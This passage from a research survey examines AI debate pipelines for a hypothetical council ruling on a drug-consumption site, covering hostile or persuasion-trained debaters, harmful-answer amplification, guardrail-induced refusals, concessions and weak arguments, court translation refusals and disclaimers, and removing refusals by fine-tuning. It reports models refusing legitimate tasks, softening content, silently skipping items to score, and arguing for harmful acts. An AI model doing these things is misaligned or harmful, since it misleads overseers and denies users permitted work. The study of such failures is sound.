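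A newcomer can also be the attacker. In groups of three honest Llama models, final accuracy on mathematics was 42%. When gpt-oss-120B took the place of one Llama model, the honest participants' final accuracy was 71% if the newcomer was honest and 22% if it was hostile.

Nilayam and colleagues use a break-even probability to decide whether an outside model is worth the risk. They calculate it from the share of changed answers that end up wrong, which was 89.1% with three Llama models, 35.2% with the honest newcomer and 90.0% with the hostile one. By that measure, the newcomer is worth adding unless the chance that it is hostile exceeds about 98%. But nearly all the changes were already for the worse in the group of three Llama models, so the measure had almost no room to show the harm a hostile newcomer does. Final accuracy gives a different answer. If *q* is the chance that the newcomer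 is hostile, the group breaks even when

$$71(1-q) + 22q = 42, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q \approx 0.59$$

This is a calculation from their accuracy figures, and it changes the advice considerably. A 70% chance that a newcomer is hostile would be acceptable by the first measure but not by the second.

### Why the studies disagree

| Experiment | Hostile participants | How the researchers reached a result | Effect |
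|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three of five, colluding | An orchestrator weighed the reports | 28.30% of correct answers lost with GPT-4o, 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra |
| Amayuelas and colleagues | One of three | Majority vote, including the hostile model | Accuracy down 10 to almost 40 points |
| Nilayam and colleagues | One of three | Counted honest models that abandoned right answers | Flip rate up from 13.6% to 30.8% with Llama, and from 8.7% to 9.1% with GPT-4.1, on mathematics |
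| Ju and colleagues | One of four, trained to persuade | Honest models' answers only | Accuracy down from 68.9% to 25.4% |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the answers are combined. A vote gives a hostile participant a fixed share of the decision, however weak its argument. An orchestrator that reads the evidence can overrule a majority, as it did in the Nobel Prize case, but the decision then depends on a single component, which can also follow a bad majority.

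Stronger models generally resisted attacks better. This was true of GPT-4o compared with GPT-3.5 in 2024, and of GPT-4o's successors compared with GPT-4o in MADBench. Accuracy fell most when a small model faced an attacker trained to persuade. Nobody has yet published a test of a trained persuader in a group of the strongest current models, which would settle how much a model's strength protects it.

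The task matters because it determines what an honest model can use to defend its answer. In MADBench's factual questions, honest models could search for and cite sources, which the orchestrator could then compare. In the multiple-choice debates, honest models had only what they remembered and a few sentences to explain it. A wrong answer also has to hold up against the right one, while an extra action may go unchallenged.

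The five models on the council's panel would have documents to cite, which helps, but they would all have the same documents, including any forged ones. Their question also has no reference answer for a careful participant to look up. The evidence supports having a model weigh the reports instead of counting votes, provided that nobody with an interest in the case can edit that model's instructions.

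These results apply less directly to debates decided by a judge. In those debates, each advocate argues for its side whether or not it is right, so the design already assumes that one of the two is defending a wrong answer. Persuading an opponent has little effect if the opponent has been instructed to keep arguing. The closest equivalent to the judge is MADBench's orchestrator, which did fairly well against colluding models, though a separate judge can also be swayed by the rhetoric described earlier.

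### Harmful requests

The evidence on whether debate makes harmful output more likely is also mixed. In *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) scored the harmfulness of responses to unmodified harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Single models averaged 1.22, while the final answers of four debate systems averaged 1.59 to 2.62.

Liu and colleagues found an amplification factor of 0.88 for harmful answers, so these were slightly rarer with debate than with a single model, but the difference may come from very few successful attacks. The attack succeeded in 2.38% of debates, and the factor implies a rate of about 2.70% for the single model. Those rates would fit two successes in 84 requests with debate and two in 74 with the single model. On those counts, one more harmful answer from the debates would have raised the factor to about 1.3.

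## How do guardrails affect advocates arguing sensitive claims?

An advocate can fail its side by refusing to argue, by conceding, or by arguing weakly. Suppose the council asks Advocate A to argue that the drug-consumption site raised crime. If A refuses, the record contains an apology instead of an argument. If A concedes that the evidence doesn't really support its position, it gives the judge a reason to rule for Advocate B. If A argues weakly, it makes general remarks about respecting everyone affected and never mentions the police counts.

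Guardrails can cause all of these even without an attacker. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to be honest, and an instruction to argue an offensive or doubtful claim can look like a request to cause harm or to lie.

### Refusing one side

In *InspireDebate*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to train small open models to debate, but found that Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B frequently declined to argue on sensitive topics. When asked to argue for the motion "We should abandon marriage", Llama replied that it could not provide an argument for that side and offered to help with something else. The motion is provocative, but arguing for it would harm nobody.

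Wang and colleagues give no refusal rate, so their result shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. Two other models of the same sizes mostly argued as instructed, so size alone does not explain the refusals. The Chinese company DeepSeek had built these two from Llama and Qwen models, using the output of its own reasoning model. The researchers attribute their compliance to greater ability and a higher tolerance for potentially unsafe answers.

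The researchers overcame the refusals by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on sample debates written by GPT-4o, covering 100 topics. Llama's score on the researchers' own 0-to-1 measure of debating quality rose from 0.393 to 0.598. The samples also taught the model how to structure an argument, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

The whole training programme, including a later stage that rewarded better debating, took two to three hours on two graphics processors. Training that needs so little computing could make a contest unfair if each party brings its own advocate. The site's operator might hire a supplier whose model had learned to argue any motion, while the residents' association used an ordinary assistant, so the guardrail would restrain only the association's advocate.

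Researchers can also avoid refusals by leaving out the topics that cause them. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) includes a set of debate questions that test whether models give way to a user's pressure. Its screening rule excludes topics on which safety-trained models consistently refuse to advocate either side, and lists the death penalty, abortion and gun control. The rule reflects the designers' view of how models behave, not a measurement. But studies that screen topics this way will provide little evidence about the subjects an advocate is most likely to refuse to argue.

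A model that declines to give an opinion may still argue an assigned side. *MillStone* (2025) asked nine models where they stood on contested issues, without first giving them arguments for either side. Claude Opus 4 declined to choose in 76.7% of trials on American socialism and 74.4% on reparations for slavery. The other models declined in 0.2% of trials on average. These figures don't show that Claude Opus 4 would have made a poor advocate, but they are a reason for the council to word its instruction as an assignment ("argue that the site raised crime") rather than ask what the model believes.

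### How a missing argument changes verdicts

An invented example shows how refusals turn into wrong rulings. Suppose a council puts 100 claims through its pipeline, and in 40 of them the advocate for one side refuses to argue. Suppose also that the refused side is right in 30% of those 40 cases, and that the judge always sides with whoever argued. The share of all verdicts that are wrong by default is

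$$\text{share of claims with a refusal} \times \text{share of those where the refused side is right} = 0.40 \times 0.30 = 0.12$$

So 12 of the 100 rulings are wrong, although nobody tampered with anything and every argument that the judge read may have been honest.

A full debate would not have got all 40 cases right either. If the judge errs in 15% of cases when both sides argue, it would have made about 6 mistakes in those 40, so the refusals add 6 more. In general, the extra errors as a share of all claims are

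$$\text{extra errors} = r\,(w - e)$$

where *r* is the share of claims with a refusal, *w* is how often the refused side is right in those cases, and *e* is how often the judge errs after a full debate. Refusals do no damage to accuracy when *w* is below *e*. If models refused only to defend claims that are almost always false, such as the claim that vaccines contain tracking devices, ruling against the silent side would usually be correct. The damage comes from claims that sound bad and are sometimes true, and "the site raised crime" could be one of them.

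All 12 mistakes in the example go against the side that the guardrail silenced, whereas mistakes after a full debate sometimes favour one side and sometimes the other. If models tend to refuse claims that reflect badly on vulnerable groups, the residents' association could lose case after case for the same reason.

Making the judge suspicious of an unopposed argument doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the judge rules against the only side that argued in one case out of five, chosen at random. It now rescues some of the cases where the refused side was right, but it overturns more of the cases where that side was wrong:

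$$0.40 \times (0.30 \times 0.80 + 0.70 \times 0.20) = 0.152$$

The error rate rises from 12% to about 15%. Suspicion helps only if the judge can tell from the documents which unopposed arguments are bad.

The example assumes that the judge follows whoever argued. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested model judges who heard a single adviser and could not read the story that the questions were about. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time. The judges were right in 54% of cases, close to the 50% they would have reached by always believing the adviser. Guessing would also have produced about 50%, so the figure doesn't prove that they always believed the adviser. Human judges did better, at 78%. The council's judge has the whole file and could check an unopposed argument against it, so the example's assumption is probably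 too harsh for a capable judge.

### Conceding

Khan and colleagues also found that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers call this self-defeating behaviour and think it unsurprising, because training from human feedback encourages models to be honest.

How often debaters gave up defending a wrong answer depended on the questions. The main experiment used long science-fiction stories and paired each correct answer with the most plausible wrong one. Debaters could usually find passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, so they rarely gave up. On general-knowledge and mathematics questions, where a convincing case for the wrong answer is hard to build, debaters often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own solutions. Rewriting the instructions did not prevent this.

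One recommendation is to give both debaters the same instructions, without telling either that its side is wrong or that it should use deceptive tactics. A model that knows it is defending a falsehood is more likely to give up. Different instructions could also produce small differences in style that might help the judge work out who is lying. In real use, nobody would know which debater to give the special instructions to.

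The council doesn't know the answer to its question, so it would have no reason to tell Advocate A that its side is wrong. But an instruction such as "make the best case you can, even though most studies disagree" could accidentally cause the same problem, because it gives the advocate a reason to concede. Small changes in wording can also matter. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of the single adviser's instructions, concessions affected a further 3% of the questions. Some changes also had different effects on Claude and GPT models.

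Concessions are dangerous partly because they can make a system look better in tests. If the debater with the wrong answer concedes every time, the judge scores 100%, even if it cannot distinguish a good argument from a bad one. The score then depends entirely on whether the debaters can already answer the question correctly, which they often can on a standard benchmark.

Suppose both of the council's advocates are copies of a model that is right about 70% of disputed local questions. If whichever copy thinks its side is wrong concedes, and the judge rules for the other, the system will be right 70% of the time, exactly as often as if the council had asked the model directly. On the other 30% of questions, the advocate with the correct position concedes. For this reason, Khan and colleagues recommend choosing debaters by how well they persuade from both sides of a question, instead of by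 how often the judge is right.

Their debaters included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, which are now old, and more recent models seem able to defend a false statement when the subject is harmless. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and people would have found the answers far more easily if it had regularly conceded when defending the false statement. That experiment did not use sensitive claims, where a model might concede both to avoid misleading people and to avoid offending them.

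### Arguing weakly

*Is Safer Better?* (Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether a guardrail weakens an argument. In the study, a model wrote short replies to hateful messages from a white supremacist forum. One might expect a guardrail to help, since the model was arguing against hatred.

The researchers used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a small open model that, as far as they knew, had no safety training. This let them add or remove a guardrail while keeping everything else the same. They tested a guardrail written into the prompt, rather than refusals learned in training. It was a short system prompt, supplied by the model's developer, Mistral, that told the model to be caring and respectful, avoid harmful or negative content, and promote fairness and positivity.

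The researchers reduced 227 messages to their premises and conclusions. The model then wrote replies of no more than two sentences, with and without the guardrail, under four sets of instructions, which told it to answer the message as a whole, its hateful parts, its weakest point, or the stereotype behind it. Seventeen volunteers with graduate-level education rated a sample of the replies, giving 285 ratings in total.

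Replies written with the guardrail were rated less cogent, averaging 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38 for replies written without it (p = 0.017). Cogency covers the number of supporting reasons and how sound they are. A 3 means one sound reason, and a 4 means several reasons, most of them sound. Ratings for politeness and for defending the targeted group were almost the same. The two sets were also about equally safe according to OpenAI's moderation tool, which estimates how harmful a text is, with scores of 0.989 with the guardrail and 0.985 without it.

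In an example from the paper, the model responded to a message that called a group of people uncivilised. With the guardrail, it described the statement as harmful and unethical and urged everyone to work towards a more just society. Without the guardrail, it replied that no scientific evidence supports the claim and that civilisation depends on culture and cooperation. A judge could weigh the reasons in the second reply, but the first mostly expresses disapproval.

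The effect was largest when the model had no particular point to answer:

| What the reply had to answer | Cogency with the guardrail | Cogency without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole message | 2.78 | 3.53 | 0.75 |
| The hateful parts | 3.06 | 3.29 | 0.23 |
| The stereotype behind the message | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| The weakest point | 3.03 | 3.22 | 0.19 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant (p = 0.014). Each average is based on about 30 to 40 ratings, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests an easy precaution. Telling Advocate A to answer Advocate B's claim about police patrols might leave it less room for general remarks than telling it to argue that the site raised crime.

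The overall finding is weaker than the p-value suggests. Volunteers rated four qualities, including cogency, and multiplying the p-value by four to correct for the four comparisons gives about 0.07. Volunteers who rated the same reply agreed only slightly to moderately. The researchers attribute the lower cogency to stock phrases such as "we should strive to", but only 58.6% of those phrases came from replies with the guardrail.

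The finding that the replies were no less safe without the guardrail is also narrow, because a model writing against hatred has little occasion to produce anything harmful. When Bonaldi and colleagues gave the same model 113 unsafe prompts without the guardrail, it gave unsafe replies to 64 of them. Removing the guardrail could therefore make replies much less safe on other tasks.

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with a current model. Nor has anyone tested the case that matters most to the council, where the advocate must argue for a claim the guardrail discourages. In the hate-speech experiment, the guardrail and the task favoured the same position, yet the guardrail still seems to have weakened the argument. The effect could be larger when they conflict.

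A model's own opinions can also weaken its case. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) had one model choose which side to defend and gave the other side to its opponent. Debaters were more persuasive when their side matched what they believed. If both of the council's advocates are copies of one model, they presumably share an opinion about drug policy, and one of them will always argue against it.

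Weak arguments also lead to wrong verdicts on subjects that aren't sensitive. Besides the poor choice of quotations mentioned earlier, Khan and colleagues found that the debater with the right answer had not properly responded to its opponent in 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong. A guardrail that favours mild, general statements could make both faults more common.

### What developers ask of their models

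OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for their models, and on most contested questions the rules favour arguing an assigned side. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec tell models not to avoid a topic merely because it is sensitive. When a user asks, a model should be willing to give the strongest arguments for a view, while attributing it to the people who hold it. The February 2025 version allowed persuasive political writing for a general audience but prohibited content designed to manipulate the politics of particular people or groups.

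Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, honesty rules apply to sincere statements, and arguing a side or writing persuasively at a user's request does not count as lying. Honesty alone therefore gives an advocate that follows the constitution no reason to concede. The constitution also says Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, in terms that their supporters would recognise. By default, Claude should keep its own opinions on divisive issues to itself, which is consistent with the refusals in *MillStone*, although that test used an earlier model.

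These rules describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models may behave differently. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude*, a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair requested the same kind of work from opposite political positions, such as essays for and against a policy. A Claude model graded whether the two answers showed equal depth and willingness. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs and refused 5% of requests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% and refused 3%. An outside test would be stronger evidence, because Anthropic designed this one and used its own model to grade it.

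The pairing is a good way to find one-sided advocates. But the same evaluation also measures how often a model acknowledges opposing views, and Anthropic treats a higher figure as better. That suits an assistant talking to someone who will hear only one answer. In a debate, the opponent supplies the objections, and an advocate that keeps raising them makes part of its opponent's case. OpenAI's rule about attributing a view to its supporters could have a similar effect, because "some residents believe that crime rose" is a weaker opening than "crime rose". The pipeline's designer would have to tell the advocates plainly that another model will argue the other side.

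### The case for refusal

An advocate's argument can do harm even if the judge rejects it. In a fact-checking system such as DebateCV, one debater has to support every claim submitted, and many of the claims will be false. A system that checks many conspiracy theories will therefore produce many well-written arguments for them. If the operator publishes the system's records, anyone can copy those arguments. Someone could also submit a claim just to get an argument for it.

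*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily models write such arguments. It measured whether a model tried to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeded, because an argument that fails with one reader may work on a more vulnerable one, and a model can address thousands of people at little cost.

The researchers wrote instructions to persuade a user of 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories. The categories were harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, the weakening of human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as violence and trafficking. GPT-4o played a user who initially doubted the claim, and also judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. Its judgments matched the majority view of three researchers 84% of the time on a sample they labelled by hand.

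Every model argued for all the harmless claims. On the plainly harmful ones, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user in 59 cases out of 100, but it refused all 100 requests when the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its guardrail blocked help with a harmful act but often failed to stop it from trying to talk someone else into the act. The exact rate of attempts is uncertain, since it ranged from 56% to 74% when different models played the user and the evaluator, but it stayed far above the 0% rate of direct help.

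Among the other models, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in roughly 30% of the harmful cases. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all requests on subjects such as trafficking and torture. Kowal and colleagues conclude that the harmful attempts broke the published policies of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All the models in the main comparison date from mid-2025 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

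The harm is smaller in the council's pipeline than in these conversations because the advocate writes for a judge, not for a person it is trying to persuade. But some claims, such as that people should attack strangers, should not be debated in the pipeline at all, and an advocate that refused to argue them would not deprive anyone of a fair hearing.

### Blocking too much and too little

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show that a guardrail can be too strict on some claims and too lax on others. Wang and colleagues found that the model would not argue for abandoning marriage, a legitimate debating motion. It evidently did argue for controversial claims in the tests by Kowal and colleagues, where only Claude 3.5 Haiku, o3 and o4-mini refused to. It also turned down only some of the conspiracy theories, so it argued for at least some claims that a fact-checker would reject.

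The wording of the requests may partly explain the difference. Wang and colleagues asked for a step-by-step argument for the affirmative position, while Kowal and colleagues gave the model the goal of persuading a user. The topics also differed, so comparing the studies cannot separate the two causes. Either way, the council could not predict from the model's name or its developer's rules whether an advocate would take a particular side. Research from May 2026 found that models have complied in longer conversations with requests they refused when asked directly, so an advocate that refuses in the opening round might not refuse in a later one.

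A stricter guardrail stops more harmful persuasion but also silences more legitimate advocates, and a looser one does the reverse, so adjusting the strictness would not remove both errors. The problem is that some guardrails seem to respond to how a request sounds. "The site raised crime" sounds hostile to a vulnerable group, but it is a factual claim that the council has to settle. A calm request to persuade someone of something dangerous may contain no alarming words until the subject appears.

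Before hearing a real case, the council could test for one-sided failures by having the same model argue each side of past disputes in turn. It could then compare how often the model refused or conceded on each side, how many of the submitted documents it cited, and whether it answered its opponent's main point. If Advocate A cited the police figures in nine disputes out of ten when they helped the operator, but in only four out of ten when they helped the residents, the council would know that its rulings were being biased before the judge read the arguments.

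## How do guardrails affect models that judge or process sensitive cases?

Guardrails can also affect the models that prepare a case file or decide the case. Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court is an example of how they can affect the file. The court hears 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year with 40 judges and over 170 clerks, according to the Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence*. In 2025 it introduced ChatTF, an in-house alternative to commercial assistants. In *Open Source AI @ Swiss Federal Supreme Court*, Brunner (2026), the court's head of IT, lists two open models for ChatTF, Meta's Llama 3.3 and the Swiss-built Apertus. Under the rules he sets out, staff may use ChatTF to translate and summarise but not to draft rulings, and a legal professional always makes the decision.

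Guardrails can interfere with even simple tasks, such as translation, in criminal cases because the rulings describe violent and sexual offences in detail. A clerk who asks a model to translate a German passage into French may get a refusal, or a translation with a warning attached.

### Refusals and disclaimers in criminal rulings

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with a test called TF-RefusalBench. Brunner co-wrote the paper, so the team knew the court's work but was not independent of it. From more than 15,000 documents of the criminal division, the team selected 648 long passages containing obscene, sexual or violent words. Three models compared the passages in pairs for severity, and the team kept the 100 most severe. Of these, 89 fell in a category covering sexual content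 and minors, and 11 described physical violence.

The original passages were in German or French, and the researchers had a model translate them so that each existed in German, French, Italian and English. Most mainstream models refused some of the translations, so the researchers had to use one with weaker safeguards. They varied the task and the languages to produce 5,200 requests, and five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered each request three times. Three other models labelled the answers by majority vote. An answer counted as a refusal if the model declined the task on content or ethical grounds, and as a disclaimer if the model completed the task but added a warning or caveat about the content.

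| Model | Refused to summarise | Refused to translate | Disclaimer on summary | Disclaimer on translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |

Gemma almost never refused to translate, but it attached a disclaimer to more than a quarter of its translations, a problem a court would miss if it counted only refusals. The researchers used the most severe passages they could find, so these rates do not predict how often a clerk would encounter the problem in ordinary work.

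Language made a large difference. Llama refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% of those into German, so a French-speaking clerk could meet about seven times as many refusals as a German-speaking colleague. Gemma added disclaimers to 41.2% of its English translations and to between 20% and 24% of those in the other languages. Writing the instruction in the language of the passage instead of the output multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. Differences in content cannot explain this effect, because the comparison keeps the passage the same.

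Refusals were also partly random. Across the five models, 18.9% of requests drew a refusal or disclaimer in at least one of the three runs, but only 6.0% did so in all three. Testing each request only once will therefore miss many refusals.

### Why a disclaimer matters in a court

A refusal delays the clerk, who has to ask again or do the translation by hand. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) points out that refusals could slow some kinds of case more than others. A disclaimer is harder to deal with because it arrives with the text the clerk asked for.

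In an example from Wuhrmann and colleagues, Gemma was asked to summarise a passage about a man and his young daughter. Its summary began with a disclaimer calling the events "a horrific act of sexual abuse". The German original uses a verb form for reporting what somebody else has said, so the passage was probably setting out an accusation, which the disclaimer presented as fact. In an appeal, the judges may have to decide whether the lower court was right to believe such an accusation.

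Such a disclaimer contains no evidence. If it changed a verdict, it would count as manipulation under the test used earlier for rhetoric, even though nobody had planned it. Wuhrmann and colleagues say that court staff can perceive disclaimers as attempts to influence their view of a case, but they did not test whether disclaimers change decisions. Someone could test this by giving judges the same translated file with and without disclaimers.

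Suppose the council's orchestrator has a model translate witness statements before the debate. If the model adds a warning to statements about drug use but not to those about burglary, the judge will read the operator's witness statements with a note of disapproval attached. Both advocates would also read the note, and one might quote it.

The wording of a refusal can also imply wrongdoing. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a 2026 study of 3,200 responses, found that most models justified refusing on ethical grounds and shifted the blame onto the user. The study did not concern courts, but such a refusal left in a case file would read as an accusation against whoever submitted the document.

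Softened wording is the hardest problem to detect, because a reader who sees only the summary has no reason to suspect it. A model judge flagged 12.3% of Llama's summaries for omitting or toning down explicit details. That figure is rough, because the three labelling models agreed only moderately about softening in summaries. They agreed hardly better than chance about softening in translations. But when the researchers read some of the summaries, they found that Llama had sometimes left out crucial details of the offence.

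### Fewer refusals, at a price

The researchers tried two remedies on Llama 3.3. One was a system prompt, an instruction that the model's operator places ahead of the user's request. They used 500 requests, half of which had previously drawn a refusal or disclaimer. A one-sentence prompt identifying the model as an assistant at the court roughly halved refusals and reduced disclaimers. A much longer prompt that expressly permitted sensitive content cut disclaimers but reduced refusals only moderately.

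Part of the improvement could be luck, because Llama refuses inconsistently and many of the requests were in the sample because it had refused them before. The researchers ran each prompt only once and say a larger analysis is needed, but a one-sentence prompt takes little effort to try.

The other remedy was to alter the model itself to remove its tendency to refuse. Refusals on the benchmark fell from 6.8% to zero. The paper reports that disclaimers fell from 7.9% to 5.1%, although the rates in its main table imply a starting point nearer 6.6%. Translation quality fell by less than a tenth of a point out of five. The share of summaries flagged for softening fell from 12.3% to 3.7%, but the original and altered models wrote summaries of different lengths, which may account for some of the change.

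The drawbacks appeared outside the court's own tasks. The altered model complied with 55.5% of a standard set of harmful requests, up from 14.5%, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 71.5 to 64.4.

Wuhrmann and colleagues argue that the court can contain the danger because it would run the model on its own machines, behind access controls, for a narrow task. They did not release the altered model. The council would have less protection if it used an altered model, because its pipeline processes documents from outside parties, who could plant requests for harmful output in them. A loss of truthfulness is also more worrying in a model that decides cases than in one whose translations a bilingual clerk can check.

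### When stating a legal purpose backfires

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* that small models refuse more often when lawyers explain who they are. This October version of the study replaces a check on 30 real documents with a much larger one.

The team tested four models of about eight billion parameters or fewer, the size that a law office might run on a single computer. They asked the models 1,000 questions about violence, sex, harmful acts, unethical acts and crime from *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. They asked each question with no introduction, then with the user claiming to be a defence lawyer, and then with the user claiming to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. They also had the models extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of 200 real Swiss criminal judgments,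 with and without the supreme-court introduction. The table gives refusal rates in English.

| Model | Questions, no role stated | Questions, defence lawyer | Questions, supreme court | Real judgments, no role stated | Real judgments, supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 18.8% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
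| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Because every question appeared in each version, the researchers could count how many answers changed from help to refusal and how many changed the other way. The increases in refusals were too large to be chance for Llama, Gemma and Apertus. Qwen had one increase of borderline significance and one that could easily be chance. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a claim to be a lawyer or court counsel than after an open attempt to set their restrictions aside.

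Kucherenko and colleagues describe the increase as two- to twentyfold. The largest was for Apertus in French, where refusals rose from 1.4% to 25.1%. Most increases in English were twofold or less. They also describe the effect as weaker in German. This is true of Apertus and Gemma, but Llama's refusals rose more in German than in any other language, from 16.5% to 53.3%.

How often a model refused questions did not predict how often it refused paragraphs from real judgments. Gemma refused more than a fifth of the questions presented as coming from supreme-court counsel but almost none of the judgment paragraphs, while Llama refused more than two-thirds of the paragraphs in English.

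Nobody has established why stating a role increases refusals. The researchers suggest that harmless questions about crime are already close to what the models learned to refuse, and that adding a claim of authority is enough to trigger a refusal. Another possibility is that people trying to get past guardrails often claim a professional role, so training against them may have made models more likely to refuse honest professionals too. Kucherenko and colleagues cite a similar result from cybersecurity, where explicit authorisation increased refusals.

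Neither explanation accounts for the apparent conflict with the Swiss court's one-sentence prompt. In the court study, the sentence was in the system prompt, which only the operator controls, but here it was in the user's message, where anyone could write it. Models may learn to trust the operator more than the user. But the court study's Llama model was also newer and almost nine times as large, and the tasks were different. Testing one model with the same sentence in both places would separate the effect of placement from these other differences.

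### Judges that decline to score

Guardrails might interfere when a model has to judge sensitive material. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) raises the possibility that a safety-trained judge will refuse to read a harmful answer or score it as less harmful than it is.

The study had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score the replies in 15 conversations in which an attacker pressed a model for harmful material. A score of 1 meant a flat refusal and 5 meant complete, usable help. Four conversations counted as jailbreaks, which required a high score from at least two judges. All three judges agreed that the model had given substantial help in those four, but the rule guaranteed agreement between two of them. Most disagreements were between scores of 1 and 2, where one judge saw a flat refusal and another saw a refusal that acknowledged the topic.

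These results do not confirm the worry about safety training. Every one of about 336 requests to a judge appears to have returned a usable score. The scores may have been too low, but there were no human ratings to check them against. Three judges that all tend to underrate harm could agree perfectly and all be wrong. Without human ratings, Owiredu-Ashley also cannot support the claim that a single judge is "provably less reliable" than three.

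A model acting as a judge may decline to score sensitive cases, as Claude did in October 2026. The developers of a small Brazilian model used Claude to grade its answers to a set of test questions, six of which concerned safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that Claude gave no score on two of those six, whatever the answer said. The reported average covered only the other four, and the original report did not disclose the gap. If the four scored answers each deserved 9 out of 10 and the other two each deserved 3, the reported average would be 9 when the true average was 7. Anthropic's service returned the refusal as a status code, so a separate filter may have been responsible rather than the model's own training.

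If the council's judge silently skipped one document in twenty, perhaps the academic evaluation, its ruling would still look complete, so the omission would be harder to notice than a failure to rule on one case in twenty.

A judge can also mark down harmless text because of a single word. *OR-Bench* describes models that labelled a question about which stock-trading methods are illegal as toxic, apparently because it contained the word "illegal". Judges can also accept harmful text. In an example from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a model prompted in Telugu explained how to run a deceptive advertising campaign and ended with a short section on ethics. The model judge found the answer acceptable, citing the ethics section. These are single examples, but they suggest that judges, like advocates, can react to how a text sounds.

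### Questions on which people disagree

Developers often train models to avoid taking sides on contested questions. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model stays neutral when it acts as a judge. They collected questions with two defensible answers, covering moral dilemmas, political controversies, unsolved scientific problems, social customs and matters of taste.

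Each of five models answered the questions directly and could say that an issue was debatable. It then judged short arguments for the two sides, either by picking the better one or declaring a tie, or by scoring each separately out of ten. Finally, two copies of the model debated for three rounds and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The table shows how often each model stayed neutral on 100 controversial topics from the debate website ProCon. In separate scoring, a model was neutral if it gave both sides the same score.

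| Model | Answering | Choosing between arguments | Scoring separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

A council could therefore ask a model about drug-consumption sites, get a careful answer that the matter is debatable, and wrongly expect the model to be just as cautious when judging arguments about them. But choosing the better argument is a different task from giving an opinion, because one side can argue better even when the question remains open. Some of the loss of neutrality may simply come from the judges following their instructions, which were to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth.

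Debate compares better with the other judging method, choosing between two short arguments, than with direct answers. On these topics, all five models declared more ties after a full debate than when they used that method. This was not true of every set of questions, but it suggests that reading replies can make a judge less likely to pick a side too quickly.

Radharapu and colleagues also swapped the debaters and found that each judge's rate of ties stayed much the same. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance regardless of who is debating, but a stable rate of ties does not show that a judge kept choosing the same side.

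In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o usually picked a side, so the council has reason to keep "inconclusive" among its three permitted rulings. The models also tended to answer "no" to scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections. If the council's judge did the same with mixed studies of crime, its answer would favour the operator if asked "did the site raise crime?" and the residents if asked "was the area as safe as before?"

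More neutrality is not always better, though. One test question asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures. People disagree about this, but that does not make the evidence evenly balanced, and the researchers accept that some questions call for a definite answer.

### Small models and current ones

No published study appears to have repeated the Swiss court test, the legal-role test or the neutrality test with the strongest models of late 2026. The neutrality results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and the legal results come from open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

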